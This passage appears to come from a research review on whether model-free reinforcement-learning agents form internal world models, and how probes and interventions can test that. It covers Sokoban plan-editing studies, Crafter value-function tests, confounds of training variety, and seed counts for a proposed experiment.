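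The researchers trained the probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. Few test timesteps therefore have close neighbours in the training data, but both sets come from the same arenas, so the probes could rely on landmarks specific to those arenas. Training each probe on many arenas at once, as the researchers did, makes this harder. Testing on new arenas would show whether it happens.

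A probe may accurately decode a variable that is only a small part of what the network encodes. Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, examined an agent that had learned to reach the place shown in a target picture. They could decode the agent's location, but its current target and camera direction had much more influence on how the network's activations were organised.

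### Comparing agents that visit different states

None of these studies compared networks whose training differed only in variety. Zhang probed simulators of two fixed games, Arghal and colleagues probed one language model whose earlier training was of unknown variety, and every ForageWorld agent was given new arenas throughout. Molinari and colleagues come closest. They found little evidence of a world model in an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, and weaker evidence in copies trained further on the test tasks than in the main version. They conclude that training on diverse data is essential, but the early checkpoint had also received less training, and the copies had received extra training on a narrow set of tasks, so neither comparison isolates the effect of variety.

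A direct comparison has to deal with the fact that differently trained agents go to different places. Suppose that the agent trained on 100,000 mazes travels all over each new maze, while the agent trained on 100 gets stuck near the start. From either network, a probe can read the distance from the start with a mean squared error of 4, which is typically about two squares. Since

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the distance),

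the score is 0.9 for the first agent if its distances have a variance of 40, and 0.5 for the second if its distances have a variance of 8. The two networks encode distance equally precisely, but the scores suggest a large difference. Reporting the error in squares alongside R² would expose this.

The most direct solution is to give every network the same inputs. A shared set of pictures is enough for networks without memory, but those with memory need whole sequences, as in the prescribed-trajectory control from the shortcut maze. The source of the sequences also matters. Anand and colleagues collected frames either from an agent that moved at random or from a trained agent that made a random move 20% of the time. Random movement may never reach the later parts of a game, and one agent's recordings may suit its own network best. An experimenter could collect equal numbers of sequences from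 each agent and from random movement, and report the scores for each source separately.

As in the shortcut maze, shared sequences can put a network into unusual states, so it helps to probe each agent on its own trajectories too. The experimenter can then restrict the comparison to situations that both agents reach, matched for position, direction and time since the start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did something similar when they compared early and late checkpoints. They used only timesteps 1,000 to 6,000 in each arena because agents early in training died sooner.

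Each network also needs its own trained probe, because two networks can encode the same fact in different directions or layers. The probes should have the same amount of training data and the same layers and settings to choose from. The experimenter should recalculate the baselines for each set of situations, since the picture alone may reveal more in some places than in others. Even 10,000 frames from one agent are evidence about only one training run, so comparing training on 100 mazes with training on 100,000 requires several seeds for each, with every seed scored separately.

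If the agents trained on 100,000 mazes have higher scores on their own trajectories but not on the shared ones, the most likely reason is that they visit situations where the fact is easier to read.

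## Interventions: whether the agent uses what it encodes

A probe can read a fact perfectly from a network that never uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k, which the output copies. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, but changing that unit doesn't change the output.

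*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined trained image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the image patches containing the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for those patches flipped the answer, even though probes found little about the count there. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use the activations.

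Causal interventions can reveal what an agent uses, and the three kinds suit different questions. Take again the agent in mazes with hidden differences in friction:

- Editing activations means changing the numbers that encode friction while the agent plays. This tests whether that particular encoding affects its moves. The danger is that the edit produces a combination of activations that never occurs in normal play, so that the agent simply malfunctions.
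- Editing weights changes how the network computes in every situation. It suits a rule that never varies, since the network may apply such a rule without ever representing it in its activations. The edit that blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws was of this type. The same weights may also serve other purposes, so side effects are likely.
- Editing the input means changing what the agent sees, such as how far it appeared to slide after its last push. If the edited input could really occur, the network keeps working normally. However, the result doesn't reveal where or in what form the network stores the information.

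### Rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, contains the most thorough activation edits in a model-free agent. Their agent used the larger of the two Sokoban designs from Guez and colleagues. It has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. They trained it for 250 million timesteps.

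Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The researchers could assign the labels only after an episode had ended, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do.

The linear probes read just the 32 numbers at a single square. Trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes in other levels, they did far better than probes on the raw input. Adding the numbers from the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

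Reading every square at once gives a map of arrows, which the researchers tracked over time. The network built several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes dropped a short route that would have blocked the agent's way and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five timesteps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, the map matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely.

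They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting time when the corridor was two squares long, two timesteps when it was ten squares long, and three when it was 14. A search that spreads outwards a few squares at a time would produce this pattern.

The edits used the probes themselves. If g is the list of 32 numbers at a square and w is a probe's list of weights for one label, adding w to g makes the network encode that label more strongly:

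g′ = g + w.

The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotating and reflecting them made 200 of each. Without the edit, the agent always took the short route. The edit added the "never" vector to every square of the short route at every timestep, and added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had made that move. The edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

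As a control, the researchers repeated everything with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length. This table gives the percentage of successes, with the standard deviation across five probes:

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
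| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route in layer 3, their mean success rate was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five random probes succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. This is probably because there are only two routes, so any vector that happens to make the agent avoid a square on the short route leaves it only the long one. Without the control, one might have credited the whole 98.8% to the meaning of the vectors. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing, since random vectors almost never worked there.

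The edits marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows changed to follow the whole new route within four timesteps. That is hard to explain if the vector merely triggered a single move.

In further tests, weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, presumably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced the success rate, especially for the agent's own route.

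The researchers also used edits to make the agent play better. They tested 200 corridor levels that it never solved without waiting. Encoding either the agent's future step into the corridor or the push that would clear the entrance let it solve levels in this set. Encoding the step worked well in layer 2, where encoding the push did no better than random vectors, but in layer 3 encoding the push worked much better. Random damage rarely makes an agent solve a puzzle that it otherwise fails, so these results are strong evidence that the agent acts on its plan.

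### From a plan to a world model

Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent has an implicit model of its environment, because its activations represent its future actions and the predicted effects of those actions on the boxes. But the arrows show only what the agent intends to do, not where a box would go if the agent made some other push. The agent carried out the new plan that the edits inserted, which shows that the plan controls its moves. The edits don't show whether the plan depends on information about the effects of moves.

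In some of their input edits, they added a wall across a planned route after the first timestep, and in all five examples they show, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the network switched to that route in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some plans as complete and stop searching. These are illustrations in hand-made levels, so they don't give a success rate, but a network that reroutes around a new wall must use some information about what walls do.

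The study doesn't show whether variety produced any of this, because the researchers did not compare training sets. They leave the role of training factors, such as the network's design and the environment's dynamics, to future work. They saved a checkpoint every million timesteps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read the plan at a checkpoint, the more additional puzzles the agent solved when given extra waiting time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the plan to look ahead, though two abilities that both improve with training will be correlated anyway.

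### The effects of pushes in the weights

A later study of the same design, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found the missing information about moves in the weights. The researchers examined a network trained for 2 billion timesteps on 900,000 puzzles. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right, so a researcher can read the plan without a probe.

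The network updates each square from its neighbours using small grids of weights called kernels. In a "box right" channel, some kernels copy activity one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Others copy it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. The shift matches how a push moves a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model. Walls produce negative values that stop a route from growing. The same kernels then carry these values back along the route and erase a dead end.

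They tested this by changing the negative values at walls to positive ones. In one large level, the planned route then ran through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse beside a negative square. In channels that represent moves more than about ten timesteps ahead, the edit prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases. In channels for nearer moves, where negative values also help the network choose between routes, it did so in 48.9%. The edit comes close to changing the world that the network encodes, but the researchers measured its effect on the plan instead of the agent's moves, and they don't report a rate for random edits of the same size.

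Another test did control for the number of channels. Wiping what the 59 plan channels had carried over from the previous timestep reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The study also shows how much a probe can understate what a network uses. On 10,000 moves, the researchers tried to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels for the agent's movement succeeded in 53.2% of cases, while editing along probe directions succeeded in 20.7%. For box movement, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the moves. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that removing features that both a probe and the model relied on changed the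 model's output much more than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

Weight edits support this account of the kernels. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on larger boards its routes faded before they reached the target. The unedited network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 squares, but multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve levels of up to 25 × 25. Much larger factors made the plans chaotic.

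The same kinds of channel and kernel appeared in networks from four other seeds, so the structure isn't a fluke of one training run. But much of it may be due to the network's design. The network applies the same kernel to every square, so anything it learns about pushes in one corner applies everywhere else. Such a network might learn the right kernels from fairly few puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues studied only this design, trained on Sokoban.

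The structure also appears early in training. The mechanism that lets one route suppress another was in place after 19 million timesteps, less than 1% of the total. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, found that the network began to benefit from extra waiting time within the first 70 million timesteps.

### Input edits and a value function in Crafter

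Naderi and colleagues used input edits to look for a world model in a different part of an agent, its value function. Their agent plays Crafter, where it explores a new map in every episode, gathers materials and makes tools. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It has no memory and sees only its surroundings and inventory. The researchers trained it with PPO and mostly studied the checkpoint at 10 billion timesteps.

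In Crafter, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. To test whether the value function had learned this rule, the researchers took the observation from just before the agent first collected a diamond in an episode. They made four versions of it: one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither. To remove the diamond, they replaced every visible diamond with stone. They changed nothing else. If the value function reflects the rule, its estimate should be highest for the version with both.

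They did the same for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe. For plants, which the agent can eat only when they are ripe, they compared a ripe plant with an unripe one. They left out states where the agent was carrying enough materials to make a new pickaxe at once. A value function that ranked the versions at random would be right a quarter of the time with four versions and half the time with two:

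| Expected highest estimate | States | Correct (%) | 95% interval | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61 | 94.92–96.27 | 25 |
| Iron with stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67 | 86.87–88.46 | 25 |
| Ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31 | 98.94–99.63 | 50 |

All three rates are far above chance. The intervals are narrow because there are many states, but those states all come from a single trained network.

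The agent itself collected a diamond in only 35.0% of 10,000 episodes. This is consistent with the test result, because the test used only states from successful episodes, with the diamond directly in front of the agent. Recognising that a diamond is collectable is much easier than finding one. Some of the failures also had more to do with the agent's incentives than with what it encoded. It ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas staying alive risked losing points for health. When the researchers added a 2-point penalty for dying, the agent stopped doing this and collected diamonds significantly more often.

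The rankings were noisy at early checkpoints and became more accurate as the agent began to succeed. The share of episodes in which the agent collected a diamond rose from 0.7% at 100 million timesteps to 14.9% at 1 billion and 30.5% at 10 billion.

### Whether the rankings require a world model

Naderi and colleagues argue that a value function that had only learned correlations would raise its estimate whenever a diamond was in view, since diamonds are correlated with reward. Their agent's value function gives its highest estimate when the diamond is both in view and collectable. They add that extra items in the inventory usually lower the estimate, because a full inventory suggests that the agent has already earned most of the available points. When they swapped inventories between early and late moments of an episode, the later inventory lowered both estimates in 89.06% of episodes. The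 pickaxe needed to collect the diamond must therefore raise the estimate by more than an extra item usually lowers it.

This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on the iron pickaxe lowering the estimate when there is no diamond. Suppose instead that the value function always adds 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for a pickaxe. It would give the four versions 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and so pass the test every time without connecting the two objects at all. A better measure is

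[V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(stone, pickaxe)] − [V(diamond, no pickaxe) − V(stone, no pickaxe)],

where V is the estimate. It is positive only if the diamond is worth more to an agent with a pickaxe, and the additive function scores zero. One could calculate it from the four estimates that the researchers already have.

The tests for water and food did use differences of this kind. Visible water had to add value, and to add more when the agent was thirsty and in poor health than in any of three less urgent conditions. This held in 82.25% of states, and the equivalent for food in 83.24%. An additive function would fail these tests, so the value function does combine some facts about the agent with facts about its surroundings.

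The opposite problem arises with stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe. The value function typically ranks stone with the pickaxe below stone without it, although the agent collects stone in every episode. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the effect of the inventory. A wrong ranking therefore doesn't show that the agent failed to learn a rule.

Even a genuine combination may reflect only a learned correlation with reward. During training, seeing a diamond while holding an iron pickaxe often came just before a reward, but seeing one without the pickaxe did not. A function that has learned which combinations precede reward will rank the versions correctly without predicting what any action does. It would also improve when the agent first began to collect diamonds, because the agent had no such rewards to learn from earlier. The growth over checkpoints is therefore consistent with either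 a learned correlation or prediction of what actions do.

Naderi and colleagues could best reply that the rule about diamonds is a fact about an action's effect. If the estimate reliably jumps only when collecting would work, it can be used to predict whether collecting will work. This counts as a small piece of a world model in the weak sense used here. But it isn't a usable transition model, because the estimate, like the one in CoinRun, doesn't distinguish the results of the agent's 17 possible actions.

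PPO also uses the value function only to adjust the policy during training. At test time the policy picks the actions, so a correct ranking doesn't show that the agent acts on the rule. A simple extension would give the policy the same edited observations and record how likely it is to try to collect the diamond. If removing the pickaxe didn't change that likelihood, the agent would not be using what its value function encodes.

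### Editing the encoded world

In the Sokoban studies, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and observed the moves, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed the signal for a wall and observed the plan. A decisive experiment would combine these steps by changing the layout or rule that the network encodes, leaving the real environment alone, and checking whether the agent's moves become correct for the edited world.

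For a layout, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose new levels with two routes to the goal, where closing one distant square on the shorter route would change the best first move.
2. Find how the network encodes a wall at that square, using a probe or the network's own channels.
3. Edit the activations so that they encode a wall there. Repeat this at every timestep, because the network keeps receiving the true picture.
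4. Use a solver to find the best moves in a level that really has the extra wall, and count a success only if the agent makes those moves.
5. Repeat the test with no edit, with many random edits of equal size, and with an edit that encodes a wall on a square that neither route uses.

The last edit should leave the moves unchanged. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to networks trained to predict their environments. An edit has to produce the intended sequence of later states, and its result must differ from the results of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

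An intervention should count as a success only if it produces the particular moves intended, because damaging the model can also change its behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), skipping part of one layer changed the model's chosen action in up to 29.2% of cases, although that edit was not meant to produce any particular action.

Five random edits are too few when their effects vary as much as they did in Sokoban. A random vector of 32 numbers also typically overlaps with the intended direction by about 1/√32, or 18%, and it may push the activations to values they never take. A stricter control would take the difference between the activations in two real situations that have nothing to do with the wall and scale it to the length of the intended edit.

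Suppose the agent has worked out that it slides one square after a push, and the experimenter edits its memory to encode three. If the agent uses this rule, it should stop pushing earlier before a ledge, and it should try to cross gaps that require a three-square slide. An edit that only triggered a habit of braking could not produce both changes. If the rule never varied in training, the network may hold it only in its weights, and the experimenter would have to edit those.

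A failed intervention would be harder to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that a probe could read how committed the model was to an action from its activations quite accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.77. No edit to those activations reliably steered the action, but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the activations irrelevant. The network may also store the information elsewhere, and a non-linear probe gives no single direction in which to edit.

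### Comparing the edits across training sets

To test the effect of variety, the experimenter would apply the edit to agents trained on 100 and on 100,000 mazes, using the same new levels. Raw success rates aren't directly comparable, because the agents differ in competence. An agent that can't find its way around a real wall won't find its way around an encoded one either. The experimenter should therefore also put the wall in the picture and measure how often the agent then makes the right moves. A useful score is

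(E − R) / (W − R),

where E is the success rate with the intended edit, R is the rate with random edits and W is the rate with a real wall. Suppose the agent trained on 100,000 mazes has E = 80%, R = 20% and W = 95%. Its score is 60/75 = 0.8. If the other agent has E = 30%, R = 20% and W = 60%, its score is 10/40 = 0.25. Part of the difference in raw success comes from competence, but the encoded wall still has much less influence on the second agent relative to a real one.

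If W is close to R, the score is meaningless, because the agent doesn't respond properly even to real walls. It might respond properly in its training mazes, so the experimenter should add walls and repeat the edits there.

The edits also have to be comparable in strength across networks. Two networks may have activations of very different sizes, so each edit should be scaled to the normal variation in that network's activations. The experimenter can try the same range of strengths on both networks, use a separate set of levels to choose the best strength for each, and apply that strength to the random edits too.

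Finally, experimenters should report the probe's accuracy alongside the score. If a probe can't decode the walls in the agent trained on 100 mazes, the edit may fail only because the experimenter had no good direction along which to change the activations. If the probe decodes the walls equally well in both agents and only the agent trained on 100,000 mazes responds to the edit, variety has probably changed how the network uses the information rather than whether it encodes it.

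Sokoban would be a good place to start, because researchers already know how one network design marks walls and extends routes. Guez and colleagues trained that design on puzzle sets of three sizes. Researchers could apply the wall edit to several seeds for each size and record the agents' pushes as well as their plans. This would test directly whether training on more puzzles makes an agent rely more on its encoded world.

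## Confounds, controls and a worked design

Suppose researchers edit the activations of several Sokoban agents to represent an extra wall. The agents trained on 900,000 puzzles change their route, but those trained on 1,000 don't. Variety could explain this result, but so could differences in how often the agents practised each puzzle, which positions they reached and how well they play. The experiment needs a separate control for each of these differences.

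### Experience per environment

In the main CoinRun experiment of *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, every agent trained for 256 million timesteps. Agents with 100 levels spent 2.56 million timesteps in each level, while agents with an unlimited supply met about 2 million levels and spent roughly 128 timesteps, or about one attempt, in each. A difference between these agents could come from repetition alone.

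One control is to equalise the practice per level, but this works only for training sets of similar size. An agent trained on 16,000 levels gets 16,000 timesteps in each. An agent trained on 100 levels reaches that amount after 1.6 million timesteps, when it can probably hardly play, whereas one trained on 8,000 levels reaches it halfway through training. A study with closely spaced numbers of levels can therefore compare each training set with the next larger one at equal practice per level, even though the smallest and largest sets differ too much in size to compare directly.

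### The states an agent visits

Agents trained on the same levels can still have very different experience. In another CoinRun experiment from the same study, the researchers trained agents on 500 levels and replaced some of the agents' moves with random ones. In other runs, they increased the bonus that PPO gives for unpredictable moves. Either change improved scores on new levels more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried, such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the picture. Random moves take an agent to places it would otherwise never see, so the variety it gets from 500 levels depends partly on how it explores them. Random moves also disrupt memorised sequences, which may be the more important effect.

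An experimenter should use the same rate of random moves in every condition and report how many distinct states each agent visited in training. Testing the networks on prescribed trajectories removes the differences in where agents go.

A probe's labels can reintroduce those differences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used labels that described what the agent would do later in the episode, so Bush and colleagues had to collect separate data for each checkpoint. A change in the probe's score could then mean that the agent's behaviour had become easier to predict. A label such as "where this push would move the box" avoids the problem because it is the same for any agent in the same position.

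### Task difficulty

CoinRun levels vary widely in difficulty, so a random set of 100 may happen to contain few easy levels to learn from. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* dealt with this by drawing new training sets for each of the five repetitions. A stricter control would give every set the same mix of difficulty, measured by the length of the shortest solution or the success rate of a reference agent.

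Difficulty can also change what a network encodes when the number of environments stays the same. Chen, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Hide and Seek*, used PPO to train a network to hide from a pursuer in a simulated room with obstacles. The network had no memory and chose each move from a single first-person picture. The researchers trained seven versions that made hiding easier or harder, then used linear probes to read from the activations whether the pursuer could see the agent. The last column of this table gives the share of an untrained network's errors that training removed:

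| Version | Average survival (timesteps, maximum 1,000) | Probe accuracy, trained (%) | Probe accuracy, untrained (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster agent | 526 | 77.92 | 60.17 | 0.45 |
| Basic game | 500 | 75.17 | 64.42 | 0.30 |
| Faster agent, reward for staying out of sight | 406 | 63.17 | 60.00 | 0.08 |
| Random maps and random pursuer | 291 | 95.00 | 71.17 | 0.83 |
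| Random pursuer | 277 | 94.58 | 64.92 | 0.85 |
| Reward for staying out of sight | 236 | 94.92 | 66.17 | 0.85 |
| Slower agent | 73 | 81.08 | 68.92 | 0.39 |

The probes were most accurate on agents that survived for an intermediate time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage forces an agent to learn better features, while a strong agent can just run away. Adding random maps to the random pursuer, the change closest to adding levels, raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

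A random pursuer could count as a kind of variety, but the agent rewarded for staying out of sight did just as well with a fixed map and a predictable pursuer. Difficulty may not explain that agent's result either, because its reward depended on the same fact that the probe was reading. Chen and colleagues also report only one trained network per version, and differences between the untrained networks suggest that the test pictures weren't the same across versions. The study makes difficulty a plausible alternative explanation to variety, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect of difficulty is.

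### The need for memory

Variety can increase how much an agent has to remember. An agent that sees only nearby squares can store the layouts of a few training mazes in its weights. It can't do this with 100,000 mazes, so it has to keep track of the current maze in its activations, which are what a probe reads. The need for memory, rather than variety itself, might then cause the internal map, and a single environment that requires as much memory might produce one too.

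Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, created this need by withholding observations. At each timestep, their agent received the true observation with probability p. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, whose input was the previous observation and the agent's last move. The researchers trained both networks only to earn reward, so nothing directly required the second one to predict anything. (The agent had a component reserved for this purpose, so it wasn't model-free in the usual sense.)

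The agent could still swing a pole upright and balance it with only 10% of the true observations. Freeman and colleagues then trained new agents only in the second network's imitation of the task and moved them to the real one. The most useful imitations came from training in which the agent saw about 3% to 5% of the true observations. When the agent saw most of them, it didn't need the second network, so that network never learned the dynamics. The physics was the same in every run, so variety can't explain the difference.

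Their car-racing experiment used a new random track in every trial, but how useful the second network's features were for driving still depended on p. On average, they were most useful when p was around 40%. Track variety alone evidently did not determine what the network learned.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents with no built-in model to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own position and heading. In houses they had never entered, they reached the target 95.1% of the time, while agents without memory almost never did.

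To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, trained to use such memories, and sent it between the same two points. The second agent scored 85.0 for path efficiency, compared with 62.9 for the first, and it took shortcuts through places the first agent hadn't visited. It scored 13 points higher than agents that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network. The untrained network had been taken along the same path, so that comparison is a good control for the states visited. A decoder could also draw rough floor plans from the memory. They overlapped the true plans by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network.

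When the researchers repeated the decoding with an agent that had a depth camera, the results were inconclusive. The untrained network did slightly better on overlap (42.9% to 40.1%), but the trained one did better on accuracy averaged over open and blocked space (61.8% to 53.1%). The sighted agent had also trained on many houses, so that alone doesn't seem to guarantee a readable map. But the sighted and blind agents also had different networks and training houses, so this is only weak evidence that blindness caused the difference.

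Wijmans and colleagues trained their main blind agents in 483 houses and other blind agents in a single house each. The single-house agents learned the shortest paths in their own house and never succeeded anywhere else. This may not be due to the lack of variety alone, because they also used fixed coordinates for the house, while the main agents' coordinates were reset in every episode. An agent with fixed coordinates always knows where it is in a familiar house and has little need to build a map. Training agents in 1, 10, 100 and 483 houses with the same kind of coordinates would show how much the number of houses matters.

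An experimenter can separate the two causes by varying the need for memory and the number of levels independently. If agents with few levels and a strong need for memory have as good a world model as agents with many levels, variety isn't necessary.

### Network size and design

A network's design may supply part of the structure that an experimenter attributes to training. Freeman and colleagues compared two designs for their second network in a grid world with apples and fires. A convolutional network can easily represent a move to the right as a shift of the whole picture to the left. Theirs had 1,201 weights and learned readable rules for some of the moves. A fully connected network with 10,650 weights could represent better predictions, but it learned nothing they could interpret. Agents with the fully connected network scored only a little lower than agents with the convolutional one.

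A study that uses only one network can't show whether variety would have the same effect in another. To find out, the experimenter has to repeat the comparison with other networks, at least for the smallest and largest training sets. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses a similar plan for a different question, comparing several kinds of recurrent network, trained either by PPO or by an evolutionary method, on tasks from grid mazes to Procgen games.

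Tuning the training settings on only one training set favours that condition, because the best weight penalty for 500 levels may be a poor choice for 100,000. The experimenter can use the same settings throughout or put the same effort into tuning each condition.

### Competence as a link in the chain

Variety could produce a world model just by making agents competent enough for the theorems to apply, so competence may be part of how variety works as well as a rival explanation.

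If that were the full explanation, comparing only agents with equal success on new levels would remove the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

Matching agents on performance can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose that agents trained on 100 levels succeed in 60% of new levels on average, and agents trained on 100,000 levels succeed in 90%. Suppose also that variety has no effect on the accuracy of an agent's world model, which averages 0.50. Luck early in training either raises an agent's success rate by 15 points and its model's accuracy by 0.15, or lowers both by the same amounts. An experimenter who compares agents at 75% success will pick lucky agents trained on 100 levels and unlucky ones trained on 100,000. Their models have accuracies of 0.65 and 0.35, so variety appears to make the model much worse.

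Matching can also exaggerate the benefit of variety. The 100-level agents that reach 75% may be the ones that found a good shortcut, such as following walls, and those agents may have unusually poor models.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All agents after equal total training | Do more levels lead to a better world model, by any route? |
| Agents with equal practice per level | Does the effect remain when no agent has repeated its levels more often? |
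| Agents with equal success on new levels | Do equally competent agents differ internally, for whatever reason? |
| Agents with the same levels, some with extra help in learning | Does greater competence bring a better model when variety stays the same? |

The main comparison should be the one after equal total training. The extra help in the last row could be expert demonstrations. These let the experimenter change competence directly instead of selecting agents by their scores, but they might also teach the network something about the environment.

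Some tasks don't require an accurate model. Freeman and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole that is already nearly upright. A wide range of wrong models of the pole's physics yield controls that still steady the real pole. An experiment on variety therefore needs a task in which wrong predictions lead to bad moves.

Competence here should mean success on new levels, not a small gap between performance on training levels and new ones. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the gap is small in some Procgen games only because the agents do badly on both.

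### An illustrative design

Nobody has run the following illustrative design. The game is a maze with a slippery floor. After each push, the mouse slides a number of squares set by the level, unless a wall stops it first. The picture doesn't show this number. The agent sees the whole maze and has a recurrent memory. It must visit two marked squares in a stated order before going to the cheese, because the theorem about goals gives no information about a single sub-goal.

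1. **Number of levels.** The training sets have 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 levels.
2. **Range.** The mouse slides three or four squares in the narrow range and one to six in the wide range. Each distance is about equally common in every training set. Four numbers of levels and two ranges make eight conditions.
3. **Training.** Every agent has the same network and settings and trains for 1,024 million timesteps. This gives about 10 million timesteps per level in the smallest sets and about 10,000 in the largest.
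4. **Drawing the levels.** Each seed gets a new training set with the same mix of difficulty, so that the results don't depend on one lucky set.
5. **Checkpoints.** The experimenter saves 11 checkpoints, at 1 million timesteps and after each doubling. The main comparison uses the last one.
6. **Dynamics probe.** A probe reads from the memory where each of the four possible pushes would take the mouse. All networks receive the same recordings from new mazes with distances of three and four, which occur in both ranges. The score is the share of errors removed compared with a probe that sees only the recent pictures and moves.
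7. **Intervention.** The experimenter changes the encoded distance from three to four, or from four to three, and leaves the real floor alone. The edit succeeds if the agent makes the moves that a solver finds best for the encoded distance. The test uses only mazes where those moves differ from the best moves for the real distance, and random edits give the rate expected by chance.

The checkpoints also allow comparisons at roughly equal practice per level. After 128 million timesteps, an agent trained on 10,000 levels has averaged about 13,000 timesteps per level, close to what an agent trained on 100,000 levels has averaged by the end of training.

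The memory problem arises in this game. An agent trained on 100 levels can recognise a maze from its picture and recall the distance from its weights, but an agent trained on 100,000 levels has to test the floor and remember the result. A ninth condition therefore combines each of 100 layouts with all six distances, for 600 levels. Agents trained on these levels can't tell the distance from the picture, so they also have to test the floor and remember the result.

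The experimenter should also train a few agents on the extra task of predicting where each push will take the mouse. If the probe and the edit fail even in these agents, the methods are too weak for a negative result in the other agents to be good evidence that they lack a world model.

### How many seeds

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.10 in intervention success between two conditions, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.08. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the normal approximation for the number of seeds per condition is

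n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.08² / 0.10² ≈ 10.04.

Rounding up gives 11 seeds per condition, so the eight main conditions need 88 runs and the ninth adds 11 more. Testing each agent on more mazes can't replace seeds, because it only measures the same agents more precisely.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more seeds, since halving the difference quadruples the number needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to a spread of 0.05 between seeds. Detecting a difference of five percentage points then takes 16 seeds per condition, and detecting two points takes about 99, which almost nobody runs.

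With only a few seeds, identical conditions can look different. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer got a similar result with a different algorithm (p = 0.031) in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

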